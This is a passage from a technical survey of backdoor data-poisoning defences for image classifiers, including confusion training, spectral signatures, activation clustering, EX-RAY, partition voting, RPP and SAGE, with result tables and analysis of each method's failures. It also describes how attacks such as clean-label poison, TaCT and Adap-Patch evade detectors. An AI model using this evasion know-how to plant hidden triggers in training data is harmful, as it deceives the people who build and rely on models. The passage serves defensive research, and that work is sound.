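5. Train one model on each group and let the models vote on the label of every image. Discard most of the images whose label loses the vote.
6. Train a new model on the remaining images, and take back discarded images if it agrees with their labels.

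The researchers run the first four steps three times, which gives 24 voting models. Voting works if at least half of the data is clean and models trained on clean groups are right about most other clean images but wrong about at least half of the poisoned ones.

The table shows how often the defence reduced the attacker's success rate to below 1%. The researchers counted an attack on an image as successful only if the model classified that image correctly without the trigger. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

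| Dataset | Attack | Successful defences |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small patch, one class relabelled as another | 22 of 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small patch, all classes relabelled as one | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small patch, every class relabelled as a different one | 8 of 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Larger picture, such as a peace sign | 12 of 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean-label, images made harder | 41 of 45 |
| GTSRB | Small patch | 17 of 24 |
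| GTSRB | Larger picture | 22 of 24 |

The defence, which uses inverse self-paced learning, held in 134 of 165 cases. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from about 93% to 91%. In most tests with small patches, the method wrongly discarded between 3,600 and 4,000 clean images. The defence held in 20 of 24 cases where the attacker also used inverse self-paced learning to choose which images to poison.

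More poison made the defence less reliable. It succeeded in 50 of 55 cases when the attacker poisoned 5% of a class, but in only 36 of 55 at 20%. In one attack, the researchers added a patch to pictures of birds and relabelled them as dogs. The defence missed 47 of 500 poisoned images, but when there were 1,000 it missed 981, and the backdoor still worked 74.4% of the time. There were presumably enough poisoned images by then to win the vote, at least among pictures of birds and dogs.

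### Correct labels and the compatibility test

A picture of an airplane with a red square added is still a good picture of an airplane. If its label is correct, training on it should help the model classify other airplanes, so the picture can pass the test. Khaddaj and colleagues make this criticism and say that suitable clean-label attacks could escape detection.

Jin, Sun and Rinard partly confirmed this in experiments. They took an eighth of the clean CIFAR-10 images, added more and more poison to one class, and measured how accuracy on the clean images changed. With mislabelled poison, accuracy fell in the class the poisoned images came from and hardly changed in the others. With clean-label poison, accuracy rose in the poisoned class but fell in the others, and overall accuracy dropped slightly.

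The clean images as a whole were therefore incompatible with the clean-label poison, but a subset made up mostly of the poisoned class would probably have benefited from it. In that case the theorem does not apply, because it requires every subset to be incompatible. The defence still succeeded in 41 of 45 clean-label cases. The attacker had distorted the poisoned images towards other classes before adding the patch, so a model that learned to call them airplanes also called some real birds airplanes. The defence probably detected the poison because of this harm to the other classes.

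A simple clean-label attack leaves out the distortion, so it should be harder to catch. This is consistent with the comparison by Khaddaj and colleagues, where inverse self-paced learning did worst in the setting with the most undistorted poison.

The test can also reject genuine features. In the vehicle dataset described earlier, a few vans have a small blue light on the roof and the label "emergency vehicle". Training on these vans does not help a model recognise ordinary vans and may make it worse at doing so. If the dataset contains many fire engines with blue lights, the vans will be compatible with those and can survive the vote. Otherwise, their test results will be much like those of the frogs with red squares.

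### Confusion training

A second approach is to make the ordinary contents of the images useless and see which images the model can still classify. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, do this with a small set of trusted photographs, usually 2,000. Their method, confusion training, has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspicious dataset in the normal way.
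2. Use it to guess the labels of the trusted photographs, so that nobody has to label them by hand.
3. Continue training on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspicious dataset and keeps its labels. The other contains trusted photographs, each with a random label different from the guess in step 2.
4. Discard the suspicious images with the highest loss and repeat the procedure on the rest, which contain a growing share of poison.
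5. Flag the images whose given label the final model still predicts. To reduce false alarms, do this only for classes that a clustering method picks out as possible targets.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\ell = \frac{\ell(\tilde{X}, \tilde{Y}) + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell(X', Y^*)}{\lambda}$$

where $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ are the suspicious images and their labels, $X'$ the trusted images, and $Y^*$ the random labels. With a large $\lambda$, the trusted images dominate. Their labels change every time, so the model cannot memorise them.

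In the red-square attack, training on trusted frogs with labels such as "truck" or "cat" stops the model from using the contents of a frog picture to classify it. No trusted photograph contains a red square, so no trusted example contradicts the link between the square and "airplane". At the end, the model still labels frogs with squares "airplane", but it misclassifies most ordinary images. It does worse on them than random guessing because the random labels never include the one guessed in step 2.

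The table shows the results for some of the attacks on CIFAR-10. In the Adap-Patch attack, some of the images with the trigger keep their correct labels, which makes the poison harder to find.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Poison found, 2,000 trusted images | Clean images flagged | Poison found, 250 trusted images | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.2% | – | 12.5% |
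| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 14.4% |
| Clean-label, images made harder | 99.8% | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 13.7% |
| Slight warping | 93.9% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 95.6% | 10.8% |
| Adap-Patch | 100% | 96.0% | 2.8% | 84.3% | 17.2% |

When Qi and colleagues deleted the images flagged by confusion training and retrained, each of the eleven attacks they tested on CIFAR-10 succeeded less than 6% of the time, even with only 250 trusted images. The method also worked on correctly labeled poison, because it does not depend on whether the poison helps with clean images. It found most of the poison even in attacks that give every image a different trigger, which many classical methods for cleaning datasets struggle with, according to a 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues.

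The method scaled to ImageNet, where it found 99.5% to 100% of the poisoned images and flagged about 0.1% of the clean ones. Qi and colleagues suspect that clean images are harder to memorise when the dataset is large and varied. The method often gave poor results with VGG16 and DenseNet121, apparently because these networks are harder to train.

At a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, the method flags about 800 clean images in CIFAR-10. If the attacker poisoned 150 images, more than four fifths of the flagged images would be clean. On a dataset that nobody had tampered with, the method flagged about 1,100 images when given 2,000 trusted photographs and about 6,000 when given 250 (first row of the table).

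The trusted photographs probably explain much of this difference, because confusion training breaks only the links that appear in them. Suppose a genuine feature, such as an unusual type of airplane, appears in 25 of the 50,000 training images. A random sample of 2,000 trusted photographs would contain one such image on average, with about a 37% chance of containing none. With 250 trusted photographs, that chance rises to about 88%. If the sample contains none, the link between the unusual shape and "airplane" may survive, just as the link between the square and "airplane" does.

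Qi and colleagues used two further attacks to test how far confusion training depends on triggers being unrelated to an image's contents. In one, an image of class $i$ with a trigger gets the label of class $i+1$, so the model has to recognise the contents to predict the label. Confusion training still found 86.6% of the poisoned images. In the other, the trigger was a rotation of the whole picture, which adds no foreign object, and the method found 83.6%. Both backdoors then succeeded less than 8% of the time. Qi and colleagues suggest that poisoned images always fall outside the distribution of clean data, and that a model can learn them for that reason. They did not test real photographs of cats in hats, where the contents of the poisoned images would be completely ordinary.

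### Changing every image slightly

Adversarial training separates features by how well they withstand small changes to the image. This makes it a poor defence when triggers are robust and genuine features are brittle, which is often the case. As the first section described, it made the clean-label sticker of Weng and colleagues much more successful, which they attribute to the sticker being a robust feature. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 90% to 79.3%, so the training suppressed genuine features while strengthening the planted one.

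The effect is largest when the attack is weak. When only 1% of the images carried the sticker, the attack's success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. With stickers in random corners of the image, it rose from 31.4% to 95.1%. A different method, which trains a network to have mathematically guaranteed robustness, also made the attack more successful. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 100%, though the network trained this way classified only about half of clean images correctly.

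Robustness cannot explain one of the results reported by Weng and colleagues. They tried a network with layers that remove noise from its internal representation. Without adversarial training, these layers gave no protection against adversarial examples, yet they raised the sticker's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6%. On MNIST the same layers lowered the success rate, and on ImageNet they raised it only slightly. The conference's meta-review of the paper recommended the more modest reading that robust models rely on different features and therefore tend to pick up triggers that agree with the class.

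Gao and colleagues showed with warping and colour changes that the outcome also depends on the trigger and on which changes the training covers. They also tested whether random changes would work, since these take much less computation. The table compares training settings with similar accuracy on clean images.

| Trigger | Training | Accuracy, clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
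| Checkerboard patch | Normal | 94.8% | 100% |
| Checkerboard patch | Worst-case warping | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Checkerboard patch | Random warping | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Faint Hello Kitty | Normal | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Faint Hello Kitty | Worst-case colour changes | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Faint Hello Kitty | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

A defender usually doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect, so the researchers combined both kinds of worst-case change. On CIFAR-10, averaged over seven attacks, this reduced the attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4% but also lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from about 76% to 56–57%. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues report that patches still had some effect at poison rates of 5% and 10%.

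As described earlier, a classifier that is protected against a trigger cannot fit mislabelled examples that contain it. Manoj and Blum also work this out for a linear classifier with weights $w$ that must keep every training example at least a distance $\gamma$ from the boundary between two classes. This means that $y\langle w, x\rangle \ge 1$ for each example and that $w$ has a length of at most $1/\gamma$. Suppose a cat $x$ has the label −1, and the same cat with a trigger, $x + \eta$, has the label +1. The classifier then needs

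$$\langle w, x\rangle \le -1 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle w, x + \eta\rangle \ge 1$$

so $\langle w, \eta\rangle$ must be at least 2. But if the trigger moves the image by no more than $\gamma$, this product can be at most $\frac{1}{\gamma} \times \gamma = 1$. No classifier of this kind fits both examples, and the failure of training warns the defender. Manoj and Blum prove that this also happens when the clean and poisoned examples are different random images, provided there are enough of both.

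The argument applies only if the poisoned images are mislabeled and the trigger is small. If the attacker adds the trigger only to images already in the target class, there is no contradiction and training can succeed. A checkerboard patch changes some pixels by far more than 16 on the 255-point scale, so the theorem does not explain why adversarial training with changes of up to 16 defeated the patch in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

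Tao and colleagues searched adversarially trained ImageNet models for natural triggers. One type of trigger still succeeded 60% of the time in the model with the second-strongest training they mention. They conclude that a model robust to stronger adversarial changes is not necessarily robust to natural backdoors.

### Adding counterexamples

A defender who suspects that red squares make a model predict "airplane" can add pictures of frogs with red squares, labeled "frog". Very few such counterexamples are enough in a simple model, such as the linear model from *Peel, Don't Whack*, in which a shortcut of size 2 outweighs a genuine cue of size 1 when the two disagree.

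Now add one example in which the shortcut points the wrong way. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ have to satisfy

$$w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 - 2w_2 \ge 1$$

The smallest weights that do so, which give the widest margin, are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. A single counterexample has removed the shortcut completely, no matter how many examples supported it.

Counterexamples, which are triggered images with correct labels, are less reliable against deep networks because these networks can memorise an exception or learn a more complicated rule. Some attackers plant counterexamples on purpose. An attack called TaCT gives triggered images the target label only if they come from certain classes, and leaves the correct labels on other triggered images. A network can then learn a rule such as "a cat with a red square is an airplane, but a truck with a red square is a truck". Qi and colleagues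 found that TaCT succeeded 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 without a defence. Two other attacks that leave correct labels on some triggered images succeeded 100% and 84.8% of the time. Planted counterexamples make the trigger less dominant in the model's predictions, which defeats defences that look for a dominant trigger.

Counterexamples work much better when they cover all classes. Weng and colleagues tested a defence that reconstructs likely triggers from a finished model, adds them to images from every class, gives the images random labels, and trains the model further. On normally trained models, this cut a sticker's success rate from 100% to 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.1% to 2.3% on ImageNet. A more complicated watermark still succeeded about 40% of the time on both datasets, because the defence could not reconstruct it well enough.

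On adversarially trained models, the reconstruction looked more like the real watermark, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.7% to 1.2%. Adversarial training may not be the only cause of the improvement, because those models were poisoned with a clean-label attack and the normally trained ones with a dirty-label attack.

The same treatment can weaken links that no attacker planted. For example, when Tao and colleagues retrained a clean model on generated patches, natural patch triggers became much less successful. For the model that confuses military bases with schools because of soccer fields, one would add correctly labeled pictures of bases with soccer fields. A model's ability to unlearn a link is therefore no evidence that an attacker planted it.

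The model's accuracy on ordinary images afterwards is more informative. If a model no longer associates red squares with airplanes, its accuracy on real airplanes should stay the same. If a defender adds many images of frogs with antlers, labelled "frog", the model will rely less on antlers and may become worse at recognising deer, for example when the rest of the animal is hidden. But if a model stopped associating hats with cats, its accuracy on real cats should also stay the same, because it can recognise most cats without a hat.

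### Mixing and cropping images

Routine data augmentation can create counterexamples even when no one knows the trigger. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. Suppose the rectangle covers a tenth of the picture and contains a red square from a poisoned airplane image. Pasting it onto a frog image produces a frog with a red square and a label that is 90% "frog". A related method, mixup, blends two whole images and their labels.

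Gao and colleagues found that both methods weakened clean-label patches but were far from satisfactory against dirty-label ones. This is probably because a clean-label attack adds no frogs with squares, so every frog with a square in the training set is a counterexample. A dirty-label attack does add frogs with squares, labeled "airplane", and these weaken the effect of the counterexamples.

Random cropping and flipping do even less against patches. Gao and colleagues used both in all their normal training, and the checkerboard patch still reached 100%. Cropping leaves the patch intact in most images, though it may shift it by a few pixels or occasionally remove it. It did weaken some of Yu and colleagues' synthetic patterns. Whether a pattern survives augmentation depends mostly on its shape, and augmentation may damage delicate natural textures as much as delicate triggers.

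### The same images under different tests

The defences disagree about the same images because they measure different properties. The table gives the expected results for some of the running examples, based on the experiments above. Researchers have tested the first two rows with similar triggers, while the other rows are predictions.

| Training images | Do they help with clean images of their labelled class? | Does the link survive confusion training? | Does the pattern survive small colour changes? |
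|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs with red squares, labelled "airplane" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Airplanes with red squares, labelled "airplane" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airplanes with a faint but genuine texture | Yes | No | No |
| Cats in hats, trusted photographs also show them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cats in hats, trusted photographs show none | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Compatibility separates the mislabelled frogs from all the other images, which helps if the attacker uses wrong labels. Small colour changes remove only the genuine texture, so a defender who treated robust patterns as innocent would keep both kinds of red square.

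Confusion training comes closest to separating planted patterns from natural ones, but it does so by comparing the training set with the trusted photographs. The last two rows could describe the same training images, with the result depending on which photographs the defender trusts. If he took his own pictures of cats in summer, he might flag the woolly hats in other people's winter pictures.

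## What detectors assume and where they fail

Many detectors look for traces of an attack in a model trained on the unaltered training set. Each relies on an assumption about how triggers differ from genuine features. Attackers who know the assumption can violate it, and ordinary photographs sometimes violate it too.

### Spectral signatures

The later layers of a network turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer calculates the class scores from these. Tran and colleagues assume that a trigger moves the representations of poisoned images far away from those of clean images with the same label. They expect this because training amplifies any signal that predicts the label well. Their method has five steps:

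1. Train a network on the suspicious dataset.
2. For each label, calculate the representation $R(x_i)$ of every image and subtract the average, $\hat{R}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these centred representations vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Give each image an outlier score:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Delete the images with the highest scores and train a new network. For each label, delete 1.5 times as many images as the attacker could have poisoned at most.

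The covariance matrix, which describes how the representations vary, shows why $v$ should point towards the poison. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the images with a label is poisoned, and the averages of the two groups differ by $\Delta$, the matrix is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance only in the direction of $\Delta$. Suppose 5% of the images are poisoned, each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, and their averages are 12 apart. The variance along $\Delta$ is then $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 144 \approx 7.8$, so $v$ points in that direction. Poisoned images score about 130 on average, and clean ones about 1.4.

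Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group. At 5% poison, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and at 1% about 24. Some threshold then has less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images below it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean ones above it. With 5% poison, this still allows almost as many clean images as poisoned ones above the threshold.

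The original tests, from 2018, used dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each with a coloured pixel, an X or an L. In the main results, the attacks succeeded 74% to 99.9% of the time. One round of deletion left at most 10 poisoned images in all but two cases, where it left 24 and 57. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

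The comparison by Khaddaj and colleagues showed that these results did not carry over to all later attacks. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as an example of a trigger so subtle that the representations do not separate well. But Tran and colleagues removed most of the poison in attacks of this kind, so the outcome probably depends on the attack and on the statistic used to detect it.

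A small, unusual group of genuine images can also violate the assumption. If 250 of 5,000 airplanes are seaplanes with their own distinctive representations, the covariance formula applies to them as it does to poisoned images. Tran and colleagues tested a related case by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets". At most six poisoned images remained, so variety within a class does not necessarily hide poisoned images. But the two groups were large and equal in size, and the researchers did not test a small one.

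The method also deletes images from every class, even classes with no poisoned images. A defender who allows for 250 poisoned images deletes 375 from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean. If they included every seaplane in the training set, the average accuracy on 10,000 test images would hardly change.

### Clusters and robust estimates

Activation clustering also uses representations, but it sorts them into groups. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take the values from the last hidden layer, compress them to fewer dimensions, and divide the images with each label into two clusters. The clustering method always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a further test. They propose three:

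- **Size:** Clean classes split roughly in half in their experiments, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious.
- **Separation:** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. A score above a threshold of about 0.10 to 0.15 is suspicious.
- **Reclassification:** The defender trains a new network without one cluster and lets it classify the missing images. If it assigns more of them to some other class than to their own label, the cluster is suspicious.

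In their experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clustering almost always separated poisoned examples from clean ones. The first two tests assume that a clean class has no small, distinct subgroup, so the seaplanes could fail both. Activation clustering failed on the natural triggers of Tao and colleagues, where many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that also contained triggered images.

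The reclassification test assumes that a network trained on the rest of the dataset would predict an image's correct label. It should catch mislabelled frogs with red squares, because a network trained without them would classify them as frogs. It should pass cats in hats, even if an attacker added the hats, because the new network would still classify them as cats. It would probably flag the vans with blue lights labelled "emergency vehicle", although their labels are correct.

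*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem that the direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with poison. Suppose clean representations have a variance of 100 in one direction, perhaps because backgrounds differ, and 1 in another. If 5% of the images are poisoned and shifted by 6 in the second direction, the variance there rises only to 2.7, so spectral signatures would still use the first direction. SPECTRE estimates the average and covariance of the clean data with methods that tolerate some corruption, then rescales the representations so that clean images vary equally in all directions. In the example, the first variance falls to 1 and the second stays at 2.7, so the direction of greatest variation is now the one in which the poisoned images were shifted. The method assumes that whatever departs from the bulk of a class is poison, but rescaling can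 also make a rare genuine group more conspicuous.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Some defenders receive a trained model without its training data. Neural Cleanse and a similar tool, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), search the model for a patch that works as a trigger, much as Tao and colleagues searched clean models. Both tools report a backdoor if a very small patch is enough. This test assumes that planted triggers are smaller than any natural pattern with the same effect.

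*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives examples that violate this assumption in both directions. In a clean ImageNet model, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that resembled the eyes and beak of a junco, another bird, made the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. In a clean traffic-sign model, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol, and ABS found a patch that looked like the symbol. Planted triggers, however, can be large. Those in the second round of the TrojAI programme covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, and when Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms for more than 400 of 552 clean models.

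EX-RAY examines the triggers that such a search finds and tries to discard the natural ones. It asks whether a trigger merely contains the features that distinguish the two classes anyway. Let $x_v$ be an image from the class under attack, $V$, and $x_t$ an image from the target class, $T$. Split the model at one of its later layers, so that $g$ turns an image into features and $h$ turns features into a prediction. EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask $M$, with values between 0 and 1, such that exchanging the marked features swaps the predictions:

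$$h\big(g(x_v)\odot(1-M) + g(x_t)\odot M\big) = T$$

$$h\big(g(x_t)\odot(1-M) + g(x_v)\odot M\big) = V$$

The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can also cause an error by suppressing features of the original class. EX-RAY calculates one mask, $M_1$, from clean images of the two classes, and another, $M_2$, from images of $V$ with and without the reconstructed trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

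$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \,\min\Big(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A trigger also counts as natural if each mask can replace the other and still swap the predictions. Antlers should pass this test because they help distinguish real deer from frogs. In one clean CIFAR-10 model, the search did find a patch resembling antlers for the class "deer". Red squares do not distinguish clean images of airplanes from clean images of frogs, so a red square trigger should fail.

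The table shows how many poisoned models ABS found and how many clean models it wrongly flagged, with and without EX-RAY. A filter trigger changes the look of the whole image, as a photo filter does.

| Models | Poisoned models found, ABS alone | With EX-RAY | False alarms, ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
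| TrojAI round 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| TrojAI round 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms. It also discarded 0 to 30% of ABS's correct detections, which Liu and colleagues describe as a small increase in missed backdoors. In the first row, however, missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78. A defender who fears a missed backdoor more than a false alarm may not want to use EX-RAY.

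Liu and colleagues also describe two individual failures. In one clean model, two classes of traffic sign were so alike that an arbitrary small change could turn one into the other. The patch that ABS found did not resemble anything that distinguished the classes, so EX-RAY did not reject the false alarm. The other model was poisoned, and its trigger was a red polygon. The attacked class and the target class differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white. The trigger therefore shared features with a real difference between the classes, and EX-RAY classified the model as clean.

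In the second failure, the detector failed to distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary feature. We only know the trigger was planted because the competition organisers kept a record.

### Voting among separately trained models

Some defences limit the influence of any small number of training images instead of trying to identify triggers. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the dataset into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by voting. A fixed rule called a hash function assigns each labelled image to a part (*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, 2022), so adding or deleting one image changes only one part.

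Suppose 250 models classify a picture of a frog with a red square, and 140 vote for "frog", 90 for "airplane" and 20 for other classes. Each image inserted into the training data can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 50 by at most 2. After 24 insertions, "frog" still leads by at least 2, so the prediction cannot change. An attacker who alters an existing image in effect deletes one image and inserts another, which can change up to two votes.

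Levine and Feizi could certify the predictions for at least half of the test images against nine inserted images on CIFAR-10 and more than 500 on MNIST. Turner and colleagues used about 75 poisoned images to reproduce the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, far more than the nine covered by that guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the guarantee by letting each image contribute to several models in a planned way.

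*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. A trigger such as antlers can violate this assumption. If the vote among clean models already classifies a frog with antlers as a deer, the certificate guarantees only that a few poisoned images will not change this wrong answer.

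The vote limits the influence of genuine images in the same way. If a dataset split into 250 parts contains only 20 seaplanes, at least 230 of the models are trained without one, and they will outvote the rest unless they can learn to recognise seaplanes from images of other airplanes. A prediction guaranteed to survive the deletion of any 20 images cannot depend on those 20 seaplanes.

This lowers accuracy when rare examples matter. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that image collections have a "long tail" of rare and atypical cases, and that a model may have to memorise them to come close to the best possible accuracy. Here, a model memorises an example if it predicts the label correctly after training on that example but probably would not otherwise. A 2023 survey of memorisation, also titled *SoK*, concludes that mislabelled images and useful examples of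 rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training.

The lethal dose conjecture holds that if a task requires at least $n$ clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. If the conjecture is true, voting among separately trained models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible.

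### Stability under noise

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, look at how a prediction reacts to random noise. They assume that a trigger holds the prediction steady, while noise changes the predictions for clean images more. If $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the model gives an image, its score is

$$\Delta P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,\|p(x) - p(x+\epsilon)\|_\infty$$

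An image's score is the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the noise. In practice, three noisy copies of each image are enough. The defender first trains a model on the suspicious data and calculates the scores of, say, 100 trusted clean images. To aim for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the defender takes the sixth-lowest of these scores as the threshold and flags every suspicious image that scores no higher.

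The first of RPP's two mathematical claims is that its false alarm rate is at most $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen rate and $n$ is the number of trusted images. In the example, this is about 6%. The bound requires the trusted images to come from the same distribution as the clean images under inspection.

The measured rates were often higher. With these settings, RPP flagged between 5.9% and 29.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, depending on how unequal the class sizes were. One possible reason is that the model has trained on the suspicious images but not on the trusted ones, which could make its predictions for the suspicious images steadier.

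The second claim is that RPP is certain to detect a poisoned image if the trigger $\delta$ is large enough:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_t - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}_t)\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model predicts the target class when the trigger is present, and $\bar{p}_t$ is an upper bound on the probability that it predicts this class for the noisy image without the trigger. $\zeta$ is an upper bound on the triggered image's score, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Lin and colleagues also assume that noise always lowers the target class's probability on triggered images. This held for at least 99.6% of the poisoned images in their tests of four attacks.

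However, the published proof establishes the converse, that a triggered image with a score of at most $\zeta$ must have a trigger at least this large. Smaller triggers therefore score above $\zeta$ and escape detection, but larger ones do not necessarily score below it. The evidence that RPP detects large triggers comes from experiments.

Lin and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, all of which succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the largest class was twice the size of the others, the detector RPP found 87% to 97% of the poisoned images and flagged 3% to 25% of the clean ones. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the others, RPP found 52% to 100% of the poisoned images. Methods that rely on statistics for a whole class were affected more by the imbalance. On MNIST, activation clustering found 62% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of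 the others, and 0.1% when it was 200 times the size.

Clean images with a bold, simple feature could violate RPP's assumption. For example, noise may hardly affect the prediction for a large red stop sign. The limit on false alarms would not prevent RPP from flagging such images, because it applies to the average over all clean images. If a group made up 5% of clean images and RPP flagged all of them, along with 1% of the other clean images, the average would be only about 6%. Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative trusted images may cause uneven false alarms, especially for underrepresented groups.

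### Starting from verified examples

Trusted clean images show what is normal but not what an attack looks like. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that an expert has already verified a few clean and a few poisoned examples. Its usual set for CIFAR-10 contains 22 images from the suspicious dataset: 20 clean ones (two per class) and two poisoned ones.

SAGE compares every other training image with these 22. It uses a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to measure how similar two images are, on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimated probability that an image $x$ is poisoned is then

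$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(x,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(x,j)}}$$

where $g_j$ is 1 if the verified image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ determines how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE deletes the image if the result is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 gets 2/22, or 0.09. If its similarity is 0.9 to the two poisoned images and 0.6 to the clean ones, and $\tau$ is 13, it gets 0.83.

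Han and colleagues first tested three triggerless attacks, which make a model misclassify one chosen test image. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and reduced the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 5%. It deleted about 770 to 1,000 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. Against one of these attacks on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only half of the 250 poisoned images, but the success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

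The other four attacks were clean-label backdoors that poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives attack success rates after each defence. FLARE, another recent defence, checks all layers of a network for unusual activity.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 5% | 13% |
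| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 7% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 7% | 34% |

Activation clustering worked very well against the first attack but had almost no effect on the others, so a detector's success against one attack is weak evidence that it will work against another. FLARE achieved low attack success rates but left the model nearly useless, with 46% to 55% accuracy on clean images. SAGE kept clean accuracy at 93% or more, but the backdoors still worked 13% to 46% of the time.

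In one experiment, SAGE wrongly deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when Han and colleagues gave it the same number of clean examples from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose the examples at random. Twenty random images would miss about one of the ten classes on average, and SAGE would then have no clean example to compare with the images in that class. A balanced set could cause the same problem if it had no examples of a rare group within a class, such as seaplanes.

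SAGE also assumes that the verified poisoned images resemble the other poisoned images and that the expert made no mistakes. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poisoned image is wrongly verified as clean. Such mistakes are likely if people judge by eye. In a study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels.

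Verified examples help because they contain information that the suspicious dataset lacks. Suppose an investigator traces the origin of one of the pictures of cats in hats and adds it to a verified set $G$, marked "poisoned" if someone pasted the hat on or "clean" if the cat really wore it. $G$ differs between the two cases even though the dataset $S$ is the same, so a procedure $A(S, G)$ can give different answers. SAGE extends the investigator's distinction to similar images.

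### Checking a dataset in practice

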